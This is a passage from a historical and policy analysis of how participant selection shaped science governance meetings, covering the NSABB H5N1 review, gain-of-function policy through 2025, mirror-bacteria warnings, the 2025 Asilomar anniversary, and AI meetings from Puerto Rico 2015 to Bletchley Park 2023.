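Osterholm objected to the speakers NIH had chosen to address the board, not to the members who voted. The speakers who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He wrote that the board heard from nobody who tracked and controlled H5N1 on the front line, although much of the case for publication was that it would help such people. The security briefing had not covered careless scientists who might repeat the work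 in unsafe laboratories, or an attack on livestock. He thought the meeting had been more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports Patterson's reply. She wrote that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She said that a Department of Agriculture official and a WHO assistant director-general had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. On the question of a disinterested expert, she replied that the board already consisted of experts chosen for their impartiality, and that Osterholm had himself presented some of the views he considered missing.

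Osterholm said he had tried to get a group of senior influenza experts invited, but Patterson said he had not suggested anyone. NIH also saw a need for extra influenza experts, which weakens her point about the board's own expertise. But Osterholm had a chance to object to the programme beforehand, and his vote for Kawaoka's paper suggests that the new evidence persuaded critics as well as supporters.

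Patterson also explained that NIH had invited the extra experts partly to present data from the Geneva meeting. The WHO official she mentioned held the same post as Keiji Fukuda, who had announced the Geneva group's conclusions to the press. The WHO's choice of participants therefore probably influenced what the American board heard a few weeks later, even though the board's membership hardly changed. Comparing the two lists would not reveal this influence.

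On 20 April 2012, NIH announced that the US government had accepted the board's advice. The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work, and the American board had no authority over that review.

### Rival petitions and a funding pause

The next dispute was over whether scientists should do such experiments at all. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is routine, and the dispute concerned the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

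In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. These scientists wanted researchers to curtail experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do this work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Both groups gathered signatures, so their members had chosen themselves. The signatures made the division among scientists visible before the government convened anybody, and inviting only one side would have been hard to defend.

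In October 2014 the White House announced a review and paused new federal funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Accidents at government laboratories had prompted the decision, although none had involved gain-of-function research. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

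The government asked the NSABB for recommendations and asked the National Academies, which advise it on science, to hold two public symposia. The NSABB held six public meetings during the review. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed risks and benefits, and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid wrote an ethical analysis. The process was much more open than the two-day meeting in Geneva, and the question had moved from whether to publish such research to whether to fund it. Samuel Stanley, by then the NSABB's chair, explained that dangerous research was very hard to control once a paper was ready.

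Supporters and critics of the research both spoke at the board meeting that appears to have opened the review. NIH's slides from the meeting include a talk by Lipsitch on risks and alternatives. Arturo Casadevall made the case for the experiments, Kawaoka described his own influenza research, and others covered ethics, laboratory safety and the mathematics of risk. Judging by the titles, more speakers supported the research than opposed it.

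Gryphon had eight months for its assessment. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the board that it covered laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The firm measured how much more risk the research carried than work on natural strains of the same pathogens. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of altering a virus, but it does not settle whether the total risk is acceptable, which depends on who would bear it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt whether any such assessment could be reliable, because data on accidents are scarce and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others answer that analysts in many fields have to work with incomplete data.

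### Who spoke and who listened in March 2016

The second symposium took place in Washington on 10 and 11 March 2016. About 125 people attended and more than 200 others watched the webcast, according to the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (Millett, Husbands et al., 2016). NIH, which funded much of the research under review, paid for the symposium with the MacArthur Foundation and the Wellcome Trust (Millett, Husbands et al., 2016, front matter).

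A planning committee under Harvey Fineberg, a physician who headed a large foundation, organised the programme. Not counting moderators who only introduced a session, 29 people spoke or sat on panels. The National Academies' *Symposium Agenda* (2016) groups them as follows.

| Session | Speakers and panellists |
|---|---|
| Welcome | Two leaders of the National Academies, one White House official and one NIH official |
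| Draft recommendations | The chairs of the NSABB and the planning committee |
| Risk and benefit assessment | Casagrande and three risk analysts |
| American policy | Two federal officials and two members of research institutions' safety committees |
| Policy abroad | The European Commission, the WHO, a body of European science academies and a German law professor |
| Safety and public consultation | An ethnographer of workplaces, a human factors consultant and a medical anthropologist |
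| Biomedical and public health views | A physician with a biodefence background, a drug regulator, a bioethicist and a vaccine company's head of research |
| International governance | Scientists from Jordan, China and Hong Kong, and Selgelid from Australia |

Lipsitch was in the audience but does not appear on the programme. Nor does Tom Inglesby, another prominent critic and one of Lipsitch's co-authors, who was also in the audience, according to the National Academies' list of attendees.

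This does not mean that the organisers filled the programme with supporters of the research. Fouchier and Kawaoka are not on the programme either, or even on the list of attendees, and one panellist, Selgelid, had criticised the research. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites him alongside Lipsitch and Inglesby as someone who considers its risks unacceptable even under strict safety rules. The best-known opponents had argued for two years about whether there should be a policy, and the planners seem to have wanted people who could discuss how to design one. The audience could also speak during the open discussion in each session.

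Still, a panellist gives a prepared talk and has a place in the summary, while an audience member has to react to the subject the panel has set. The symposium did not seek consensus, so the usual reason for leaving out a critic, that they could veto an agreement, did not apply.

No one on the programme represented laboratory workers or neighbours, although Adam Finkel, one of the risk analysts, had once been in charge of federal workplace health standards. The two safety committees on the American policy panel, from Duke University and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, included local public health officials, according to the National Academies.

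There is fairly good evidence that the participants influenced the result. The NSABB's draft used three criteria to identify experiments that needed extra review. The third, about resistance to drugs, vaccines and other public health measures, attracted the most discussion. Barry Bloom of Harvard saw no real difference between it and the criterion on how easily a pathogen spreads. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist, asked whether an experiment should have to meet all three. By May the board had dropped the third criterion and required only that the pathogen be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. This brought more experiments under review, so the change did not favour the researchers. The working group also extensively revised the rest of its draft after receiving comments, and added a recommendation for an outside advisory body after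 the symposium.

### A ban, safer methods, a regulator and private laboratories

The NSABB met on 24 May 2016 to finish its report. Its working group had considered listing types of experiment that nobody should do. The group agreed that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, but it chose eight principles for judging each proposal instead of a list of bans. Members thought principles would be flexible enough to cover experiments that nobody had yet proposed.

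Safer methods got more support. One principle allowed funding only if no feasible, equally effective alternative would answer the scientific question with less risk. At the March symposium, several participants had wanted researchers to look for alternatives whenever possible. Richard Frothingham of Duke and Philip Potter of St. Jude said that people from outside a specialism were useful for finding such alternatives. This is a practical reason to invite a broader group, since outsiders may suggest safer methods as well as identify risks.

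But the usefulness of the principle depended on its wording. During the public comments, Nicholas Evans of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether an alternative had to answer the same question or only a similar one. His comment changed the discussion, and the board decided that an alternative had to answer the same question. This made it easier for researchers to reject alternatives, because a safer experiment usually answers a slightly different question.

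The idea of an independent regulator got much less attention. The board wanted a panel within a federal department to judge risky proposals before that department funded them. A separate advisory body would then examine how well the policy worked. At the May meeting, members worried that "external" might suggest a body completely outside the federal government, so they deleted the word. Rolan Clark, a member of the public, proposed online that a single government department should ensure common procedures in all biological laboratories. The meeting summary records no discussion of his proposal, or of taking the final decision away from the departments that pay for research, which makes the treatment of a regulator closer to a nondecision than the treatment of the ban was.

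The board went further on private research, even though its main task was to advise on federal funding. Members thought it inconsistent to review a dangerous experiment only when the government was paying for it. They recommended oversight of all such research in the United States, and of research by American companies abroad. George Rudy, from a citizens' committee on high-containment laboratories in Frederick, Maryland, asked them to include foreign companies operating in the country. The summary records no change in response.

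Here the participants did widen the scope that their convener had set, but their idea was harder to carry out. Epstein had explained in March that, unlike laws, which bind everyone, conditions on federal grants directly bind only the recipients. Neither the board nor the White House officials who would write the policy could pass a law.

Michael Callahan of Harvard Medical School told the symposium that market-driven gain-of-function work was already under way around the world, outside American and European rules. He added that some countries might refuse to share genetic data with American scientists because they had felt cheated in the past. Silja Vöneky, the German law professor, suggested that laboratories should have to insure themselves against accidents. Epstein liked the idea but doubted that insurers could calculate the risk. In the end the board recommended an international dialogue.

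In 2016 the board left risks to farm animals and food off its agenda because it defined its scope as pandemics among people. Members agreed that some research might pose such risks, and suggested that others could use the same review process as a model. Osterholm had complained in 2012 that officials had overlooked the risk of an attack on livestock.

Eight people commented at the May meeting, three of them from Gryphon. The board accepted a suggestion from Gryphon's Ryan Ritterson to collect data on near misses as well as accidents. Casagrande told members that their draft did not quite fit his firm's findings on one kind of experiment. Board member Patrick Fitch, by contrast, proposed a new recommendation for a system to share the problems and decisions of the local committees that review risky research, and his colleagues added it with two extra words. The board then approved the report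 unanimously. Officials had agreed beforehand to allow only minor edits after the discussion, so later public comments would go to the White House without changing the report.

### From the 2017 rules to the 2025 executive order

In January 2017 the White House published guidance for reviewing research that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. That December the Department of Health and Human Services issued its own review process, which allowed such research to resume. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other agency issued one. The guidance covered only federally funded work, so the board's recommendation on private laboratories had not become policy.

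COVID-19 then brought a much larger public into the dispute. NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses that included work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics argued that the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules should have covered it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither did, because the experiments did not meet the criteria. Regardless of the pandemic's origin, which remains disputed, this argument was about who decides whether research fits the definition. Participants at the 2016 symposium had spent much of their time on the definition's wording, and much less on whether a funding agency should judge its own grants.

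In 2022 the government held listening sessions as part of a new review of its policies. These can reach people whom an invited panel would miss, but officials still decide what to do with the comments. The White House released the resulting policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. It combined the rules for two overlapping categories: "dual use research of concern", meaning work that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and research with pathogens that had become more capable of causing a pandemic.

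The policy again excluded private laboratories unless they received federal money. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. An official advisory board had already proposed closing this gap in 2016. The participants had put private research on the agenda, but this had little effect without a government or legislature willing to act.

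By March 2025, bills in Congress proposed a ban on federal funding for the research and an independent federal review. The NSABB had rejected a list of bans and barely discussed an independent regulator. Schattschneider would have expected such options to return once the dispute reached a wider audience. But the pandemic had also changed what politicians and voters feared, so the narrower guest lists of 2014 to 2016 may not have mattered much.

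President Trump signed an executive order on biological research on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Gillum and colleagues write that he rescinded the policy, and that the order called for revising or replacing it and for a strategy to manage risks in research without federal funding. The order also directed officials to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

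The president had thus imposed in one day a broader halt than any of the consultations had recommended. He also reopened the question of private research, which the 2016 board had wanted to address and two previous policies had left out. By December 2025, NIH had begun to modernise its oversight of biological safety, according to Gillum and colleagues, but they described no replacement for the 2024 policy. The institutions concerned had spent a year preparing for rules that the government withdrew or reopened at the last moment.

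### Forty-five people who would have had to apply the policy

On 10 and 11 October 2024, seven months before the order, Gillum and colleagues held a workshop at the University of Nevada, Reno, for people who would have had to put the 2024 policy into practice. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, compliance managers, safety committee chairs and some researchers. The organisers invited them through professional networks and biosafety associations, and sought a mix of institution types and sizes, jobs and regions. NIH paid for the project.

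The first day dealt with dual use research and the second with pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Participants talked in two large sessions and 16 small groups. The organisers assigned people to the small groups at random so that those from different institutions would mix. They promised not to identify speakers, and collected more than 200,000 words of transcripts.

Participants supported the aims of the policy but found the text long, repetitive and hard to interpret. The policy did not define important terms clearly or explain what inspections would involve, and federal agencies had not said how they would apply it. One participant said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Another feared that two institutions would apply the same rules in opposite ways. Participants also worried about the cost of unfunded paperwork and about research moving to places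 with weaker rules.

The participants knew the work and had an interest in making it manageable, so their requests for clearer instructions are not surprising. The organisers also asked about clarity, definitions and feasibility, which would have encouraged such complaints. The participants met before the policy took effect, so some of the missing guidance might still have arrived. But they were not asking for weaker controls, and other readers can check their examples of ambiguity against the policy text.

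Practitioners had raised a similar problem at the symposium eight years earlier. Frothingham reported that Duke's safety committee could not agree on which experiments belonged in the official category of concern, so it concentrated on precautions for particular experiments, where it could agree. Fitch described the same experience at his institution. Officials had heard from people with practical knowledge long before they wrote the 2024 policy, but it still depended heavily on definitions that the Reno participants found unclear. Those participants saw the policy only after officials had finished the text, too late to correct its faults. Gillum and colleagues conclude that officials should involve practitioners early and substantively.

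## The Asilomar anniversary and mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

In February 2025, ten weeks before the president's order on pathogen research, about 300 people met at Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology. Luis Campos, a Rice University historian who studies the 1975 Asilomar conference, organised the "Spirit of Asilomar" meeting with Drew Endy, a Stanford pioneer of synthetic biology (the design and building of new biological parts and organisms), and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos described three rival accounts of the 1975 conference in his opening address, one of which treats it as elitist, exclusionary and self-serving.

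### Three hundred people and five themes

Cobb, who took part, writes that the organisers sought younger researchers, women, social scientists, policymakers, and people from China and the Global South. Sixty participants were "next-generation leaders", meaning students and early-career researchers. Company founders, artists, journalists, campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, and Indigenous people who wanted control over the use of their genetic resources also attended. Participants came from six continents, though not evenly. One participant, writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, recalled being among "the few Africans" there.

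Rice's humanities school and several of its research institutes paid part of the cost, and one institute sponsored ten participants. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) also names the drug company Amgen and the funder Schmidt Sciences among the supporters. The organisers said that funders had no direct influence on the meeting's design or aims. Stevens and Newman were not reassured, because scientists rarely think money influences them.

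Some participants were invited and others applied. Several scientists critical of biotechnology applied without success, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). GMWatch was one of 49 organisations that signed a statement rejecting the meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants". Stevens and Newman, themselves critics, acknowledge that the organisers invited some other critics. Neither account explains any refusal, so it is hard to tell whether the organisers were avoiding critics or had more applicants than places.

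The organisers set five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons; artificial intelligence in biotechnology; synthetic cells, including "mirror life"; engineered organisms outside the laboratory; and the public's role in biotechnology. Unlike the 1975 agenda, this one included biological weapons, but it still left out human genetic engineering.

### Twenty-seven entreaties

Participants soon realised that they could not agree on even one position document for each theme, so small groups drafted nearly 30 statements and revised them online over the next three months. The organisers published any statement signed by at least 10 per cent of the participants, about 30 people. They called the statements "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without agreeing with every word.

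Twenty-seven passed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* and Cobb describe some of the requests.

| Subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Renewed condemnation of their development, stockpiling and use |
| Mirror life | A refusal to treat its creation as inevitable |
| Release of engineered organisms | A common way to judge possible hazards, whether anyone can measure them, and how to reduce them |
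| Artificial intelligence | Built-in safeguards, better screening and confidential logs of orders for biological molecules, and tiers of access according to risk |
| Ownership of biotechnology | Community laboratories and other alternatives to ordinary companies |
| Conservation | Further cooperation between supporters and opponents of genetic engineering, after two texts that set out both sides |

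Participants in a track on Indigenous biotechnologies also wrote *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025). Other entreaties were closer to reflections than to policy. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) is about the hopes and uncertainties people brought with them.

Nobody could block a text, as with the gift baskets at the nuclear security summits. An entreaty needed 30 supporters, so the next-generation leaders were numerous enough to publish one on their own, while a lone critic had to find 29 allies. Publication did not mean that most participants agreed.

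### A wider agenda and looser conclusions

The organisers had announced the five themes before the meeting opened, so the participants can't have widened the scope. Their influence is easier to see in the discussions. Cobb writes that the younger researchers started some of the most combative ones, about fairness, access and the environment. The 1975 organisers had preferred to invite senior scientists.

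But a broad guest list did not ensure that participants discussed everything within the meeting's scope. The organisers had raised gain-of-function research, and one of the two chairs of the pathogen theme was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and longtime critic of dangerous pathogen experiments. Yet Cobb noticed little talk about whether such experiments were desirable. Participants also did not debate gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, although critics of the technique were present. He suggests that the meeting concentrated on technologies with commercial uses, and gain-of-function research has none.

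Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research who writes for Biosafety Now, thinks participants avoided the subject because it was "too hot to handle". He argues that NIH leaders had already taken a position on the bird flu experiments but not on mirror life. Stevens and Newman had noted beforehand that the researchers and journalists who challenged the official account of COVID-19's origin did not seem to be coming. Their absence may have mattered, but a prominent critic of the research did attend, so this is a better example of silence among participants than of exclusion.

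The 2025 meeting's conclusions were looser than those of 1975. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who attended both meetings, was disappointed not to see "a really clear agenda". But the 1975 organisers had only one technique to discuss, and an NIH committee was waiting for their text. The 2025 organisers had five themes and no such committee, and the government was cutting science funding. They would probably have struggled to produce one firm statement even with a narrower guest list.

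Participants did agree to oppose biological weapons and mirror life. Few of them are likely to have wanted either, so nobody had much to lose by opposing them, and the group's size and variety did not prevent a firm conclusion.

The day after the meeting ended, the Hoover Institution and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran a workshop at Stanford where 50 scholars, government representatives and industry leaders discussed much the same five themes. Hoover's description of the guests mentions no activists, artists or Indigenous representatives. Inviting a wider range of people to one meeting may do little for them if officials can hear about the subject at a smaller one nearby.

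### How biologists came to warn against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one, and scientists who have studied the question think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

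In December 2024, 38 scientists advised against ever trying to create mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained that immune systems recognise many invaders by the handedness of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering many of their defences. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, and if it spread, nobody could reverse its spread. Laboratories have accidents, and built-in safeguards can fail. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can make medically useful mirror molecules without a living mirror organism. The group admitted that its analysis was uncertain and that most of its members had been sceptical at first.

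In February 2019, a different group had reached the opposite conclusion. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. "Everybody thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there. He later noted that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation went on to fund early work.

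Meanwhile the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work included the risks of mirror life. Esvelt described his worries to Relman over dinner in 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman could not reassure him, so he consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew. Like Berg's group, this one grew through personal contacts, but its members deliberately looked outside their own fields. They asked each expert to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

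Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first thought that antibodies would protect against mirror bacteria, since the body can make them against any shape. He changed his mind after considering how the immune system detects an infection in the steps before antibodies are made. Glass became convinced in early 2024, after Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him. He later co-chaired the group.

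The final 38 included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health. They worked in nine countries, but 25 were at American institutions, going by the list that James Smith, another signatory, showed in his *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) at a later workshop. The group claimed expertise in many branches of biology and in biosecurity, but did not mention ethics or law. Before publication, members briefed the White House, American security officials, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations.

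The contrast between 2019 and 2024 is good evidence that participants' knowledge affects an agenda, particularly because some of the same people, including Glass, changed their position. The comparison is imperfect because the technology had advanced, the first group had met to think of exciting projects, and Open Philanthropy had set out to look for catastrophic risks. Chemists had also warned in a 1992 letter to *Science* that mirror life would resist attack by normal life, so a good briefing paper might have given the 2019 group some of the knowledge that the immunologists provided.

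Self-interest does not explain the reversal very well. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had shared the foundation's grant for early work on mirror life. But the sacrifice was limited, since the group recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and wanted research to continue on ordinary synthetic cells, which Glass and Adamala both work on.

### Who joined in 2025 and 2026

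Adamala and colleagues called for a much broader discussion that included civil society and the public, and promised to convene meetings. Signatories helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has supported most of the main meetings. The fund's backers include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference whose first day anyone could watch online. On the second day, nearly 100 invited scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met in workshops. Four of the six people on the organising committee had signed the *Science* paper, and the provisional programme consisted largely of the paper's background and findings. The participants agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms. Hervé Chneiweiss, who chairs the ethics committee of France's medical research institute, called the effort the second major case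 of self-regulation by scientists. The Institut Pasteur wrote that scientists must not decide alone, and that citizens and civil society had to be involved.

A conference in Manchester that year brought in engineers and policymakers, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). In September the National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request, and Smith, who runs the fund, gave the opening remarks.

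The most revealing meeting took place in Washington on 3 October 2025. David Gillum, who had led the Reno workshop on pathogen rules, and colleagues from Arizona State University organised it with funding from NIH and the fund. More than 125 people took part, two-thirds of them online. They included biosafety officers, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff, and many worked in university safety programmes or federal oversight.

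When the organisers polled them, 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed a prohibition and 42 per cent were unsure, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025). Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent did not know and 34 per cent chose "very" or "extremely" risky. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

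The poll result is far from the agreement in Paris, even though the same fund supported both meetings. The guest list is a plausible reason, because the Washington participants had not spent a year on the subject with the people who wrote the warning. The questions also differed. Someone who thinks mirror bacteria are a terrible idea could still oppose a ban "at this stage", and "don't know" may only mean that a person had read little about them. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list as a point of consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. The discussion may have changed some minds, but the poll does not show a consensus for a ban.

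In 2026 the circle widened again, though not always by much. At the WHO's headquarters, 38 people from business, diplomacy, government, academia and civil society discussed the subject during a training programme. The organisers picked them from more than 350 applicants, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A policy group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has four co-chairs: a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, the president of the European Research Council, and Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, who both signed the *Science* paper. The fund provides the group's secretariat. The members include an environmental scientist, a representative of the Science for Africa Foundation, Relman and two more signatories.

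The warning has already had results. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing.

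### Starting from a recommendation not to proceed

Adamala and colleagues offered their advice as "a starting point for further discussion", but it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to create mirror organisms. They opposed creating such organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. By 2026 the Carnegie group's task was to recommend ways of preventing mirror life, not to consider whether to prevent it. The organisers of the 1975 meeting had also left out the question of whether to go ahead, but they assumed that the research should proceed, while the conveners of 2026 assumed that mirror life should not be created.

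Some scientists think this is premature. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argues that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He doubts the wisdom of raising an alarm so early but wants the discussion to continue. Others point out that some natural sugars, including some on pathogens, exist in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. They would like experiments with mirror molecules to reduce the uncertainty.

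The signatories have a good answer for whole organisms. If the harm could be global and irreversible, and the benefit is small, it makes sense to ask for reassurance before anyone starts. Relman adds that creating the organism to study its dangers would make a hypothetical risk real. Asking for reassurance first still allows safer research. David Bikard, who helped organise the Paris conference, said there that the environment might be toxic to mirror bacteria and that the question needed more study.

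The starting point matters more for the research in between. Adamala would stop short of building mirror versions of certain cell machinery. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop that machinery because it might produce medicines more efficiently, and he sees a large gap between it and a living organism. He did not sign the *Science* paper and would prefer rules for all synthetic molecules and organisms that might harm health, mirror-image or not. A group that meets to prevent mirror life will naturally see such machinery as a step towards it, whereas a group that meets to discuss new medicines might see a useful tool. Participants in the Washington workshop suggested reviewing this research at defined scientific milestones, so that committees could reconsider the risks as evidence came in.

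Stevens and Newman, by contrast, complained before the Asilomar anniversary that its organisers gave more thought to how mirror life research might proceed than to stopping it. They also reported that some critics wondered why a technology nobody could yet build was getting so much more attention than gain-of-function research.

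## From private AI conferences to Bletchley and Seoul, 2015 to 2024

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute convened artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at Asilomar, in the conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA 42 years earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the physicist Max Tegmark and several others had started the think tank in 2014. By the end of 2023 governments were convening meetings on the same risks and inviting companies as well as other states.

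### Eighty guests and no reporters

The Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute counted about 80 attendees. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the organising committee, five of whom worked for Microsoft or for Google, which had recently bought the AI laboratory DeepMind. The guests included Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Katja Grace, who published her study of the 1975 conference in 2015. Unlike Berg in 1975, the institute kept reporters out, and asked guests not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission.

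The organisers wanted to find research that would help people gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. They gave half a day each to jobs and the economy, to how and when someone might build AI as capable as a human, to whether such a system might rapidly improve itself, and to law and ethics. On the last morning, a law professor and Google's general counsel were among those who discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does harm. The presence of many developers evidently did not prevent a discussion of liability, at least at a meeting where nobody had to decide anything.

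### Ninety per cent for every principle

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only". In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger who attended the second conference mentions meeting the philosopher David Chalmers and the makers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The institute quoted another guest who enjoyed catching up with old friends because "we run in the same circles".

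The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference produced its 23 principles. Before the meeting, the organisers read reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed these into a set of principles. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the set heavily. At Asilomar, small groups suggested new principles and rewrote old ones, sometimes producing several competing versions of the same principle. The organisers asked everyone which versions they supported and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent backed.

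These guests had more say over the wording than those of 1975, who had only a morning to amend their text. But the threshold gave a small minority a veto, since with 100 people voting, 11 could remove a principle by withholding their support. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in 2025, by contrast, a statement needed only 10 per cent support to be published.

The 90 per cent rule favoured wording that few people could object to. One principle, for example, is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, "there being no consensus". The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI. Participants could therefore support every principle without agreeing on which risks mattered most.

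In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the institute for borrowing a model that people in biotechnology had already judged out of date. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the four lawyers at the 1975 conference, organised a meeting of scientists, philosophers, historians and officials to reassess it. They concluded that it was no longer a good example to follow, partly because strong commercial interests had made it hard for scientists to govern themselves credibly. Blue and Hogan argue that the AI version kept the public out, strengthened companies' control over regulation and promoted longtermism, which gives priority to protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe.

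The commercial objection is their best one, since AI companies in 2017 had far more money at stake than biologists did in 1975. Their claim that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent is weaker, because the principle that bothered Weld is only that people should not rule it out. Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers who set the agenda in 1975 would themselves be governed by the resulting rules. The same was largely true in Puerto Rico, where the organising committee consisted of AI developers and academics.

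In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. According to Blue and Hogan, the letter quoted one of the Asilomar principles in support. A pause would probably not have passed the 90 per cent test in 2017. But the proposal was now well known, and the institute was invited to the first government summit on the subject.

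### Who came to Bletchley Park

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries, not counting the host.

| Group | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States |
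| Academia and civil society | 46 | Among others, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for AI Safety, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Future of Life Institute, Mozilla Foundation, RAND and many universities |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | Among others, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Tencent and xAI |
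| International organisations | 7 | The Council of Europe, European Commission, Global Partnership on AI, International Telecommunication Union, OECD, UNESCO and United Nations |

A third of the entries on the attendee list were companies or industry bodies, and half of those were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). UKTN also reported that Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, had said beforehand that only companies "building the most powerful models" would come, so that others could scrutinise them. That rule explains OpenAI's presence, but not that of Sony or the trade association techUK.

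The academic and civil society group was larger and more mixed. Some members worried mainly about extreme risks, and others, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, about harm that AI was already doing. No trade union was on the list. The organisers had said they limited numbers to about 100 partly because the venue was small, but about 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Lack of space therefore does not explain well why no union was there.

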